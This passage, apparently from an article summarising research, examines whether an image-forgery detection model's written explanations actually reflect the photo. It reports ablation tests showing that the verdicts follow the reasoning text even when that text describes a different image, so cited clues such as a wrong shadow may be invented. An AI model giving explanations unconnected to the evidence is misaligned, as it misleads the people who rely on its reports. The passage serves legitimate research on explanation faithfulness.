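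Verdicts can depend on the boxed region even without written reasoning. For the version that writes only a verdict and boxes, removing the boxed region reversed 58.6 percent of the verdicts on edited photos, while removing a random region reversed 23.1 percent. That gap is nearly as large as the reasoning model's.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with text it had written about a different image. The model then called every image authentic if the text came from an authentic photo, and edited if it came from an edited one. The reasoning therefore determined the verdict, which is one meaning of a faithful explanation. But the reasoning was not reliably connected to the photo. If the model wrote that the man's shadow was wrong, it would call the photo forged whatever the shadow looked like.

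The training texts were a poor model for that connection, since human reviewers rated them fully acceptable only 19.3 percent of the time. The two reviewers agreed on 72.5 percent of the texts. They could see language models' assessments while they worked, which may have influenced them.

These tests used a model that detects edits hardly better than chance, so an accurate model may behave differently. Udayanga and colleagues published examples in which their model's explanations include plausible clues, but they didn't remove those clues to see whether the verdict changed. Researchers could test such a model further by altering one cited detail at a time. If the explanation is that a man's shadow points the wrong way, they could correct only the shadow. The model's next explanation should then omit the shadow, and its confidence in the verdict should fall. People would also need to check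 the explanations for authentic photos, where any reported sign of forgery is either invented or misread.
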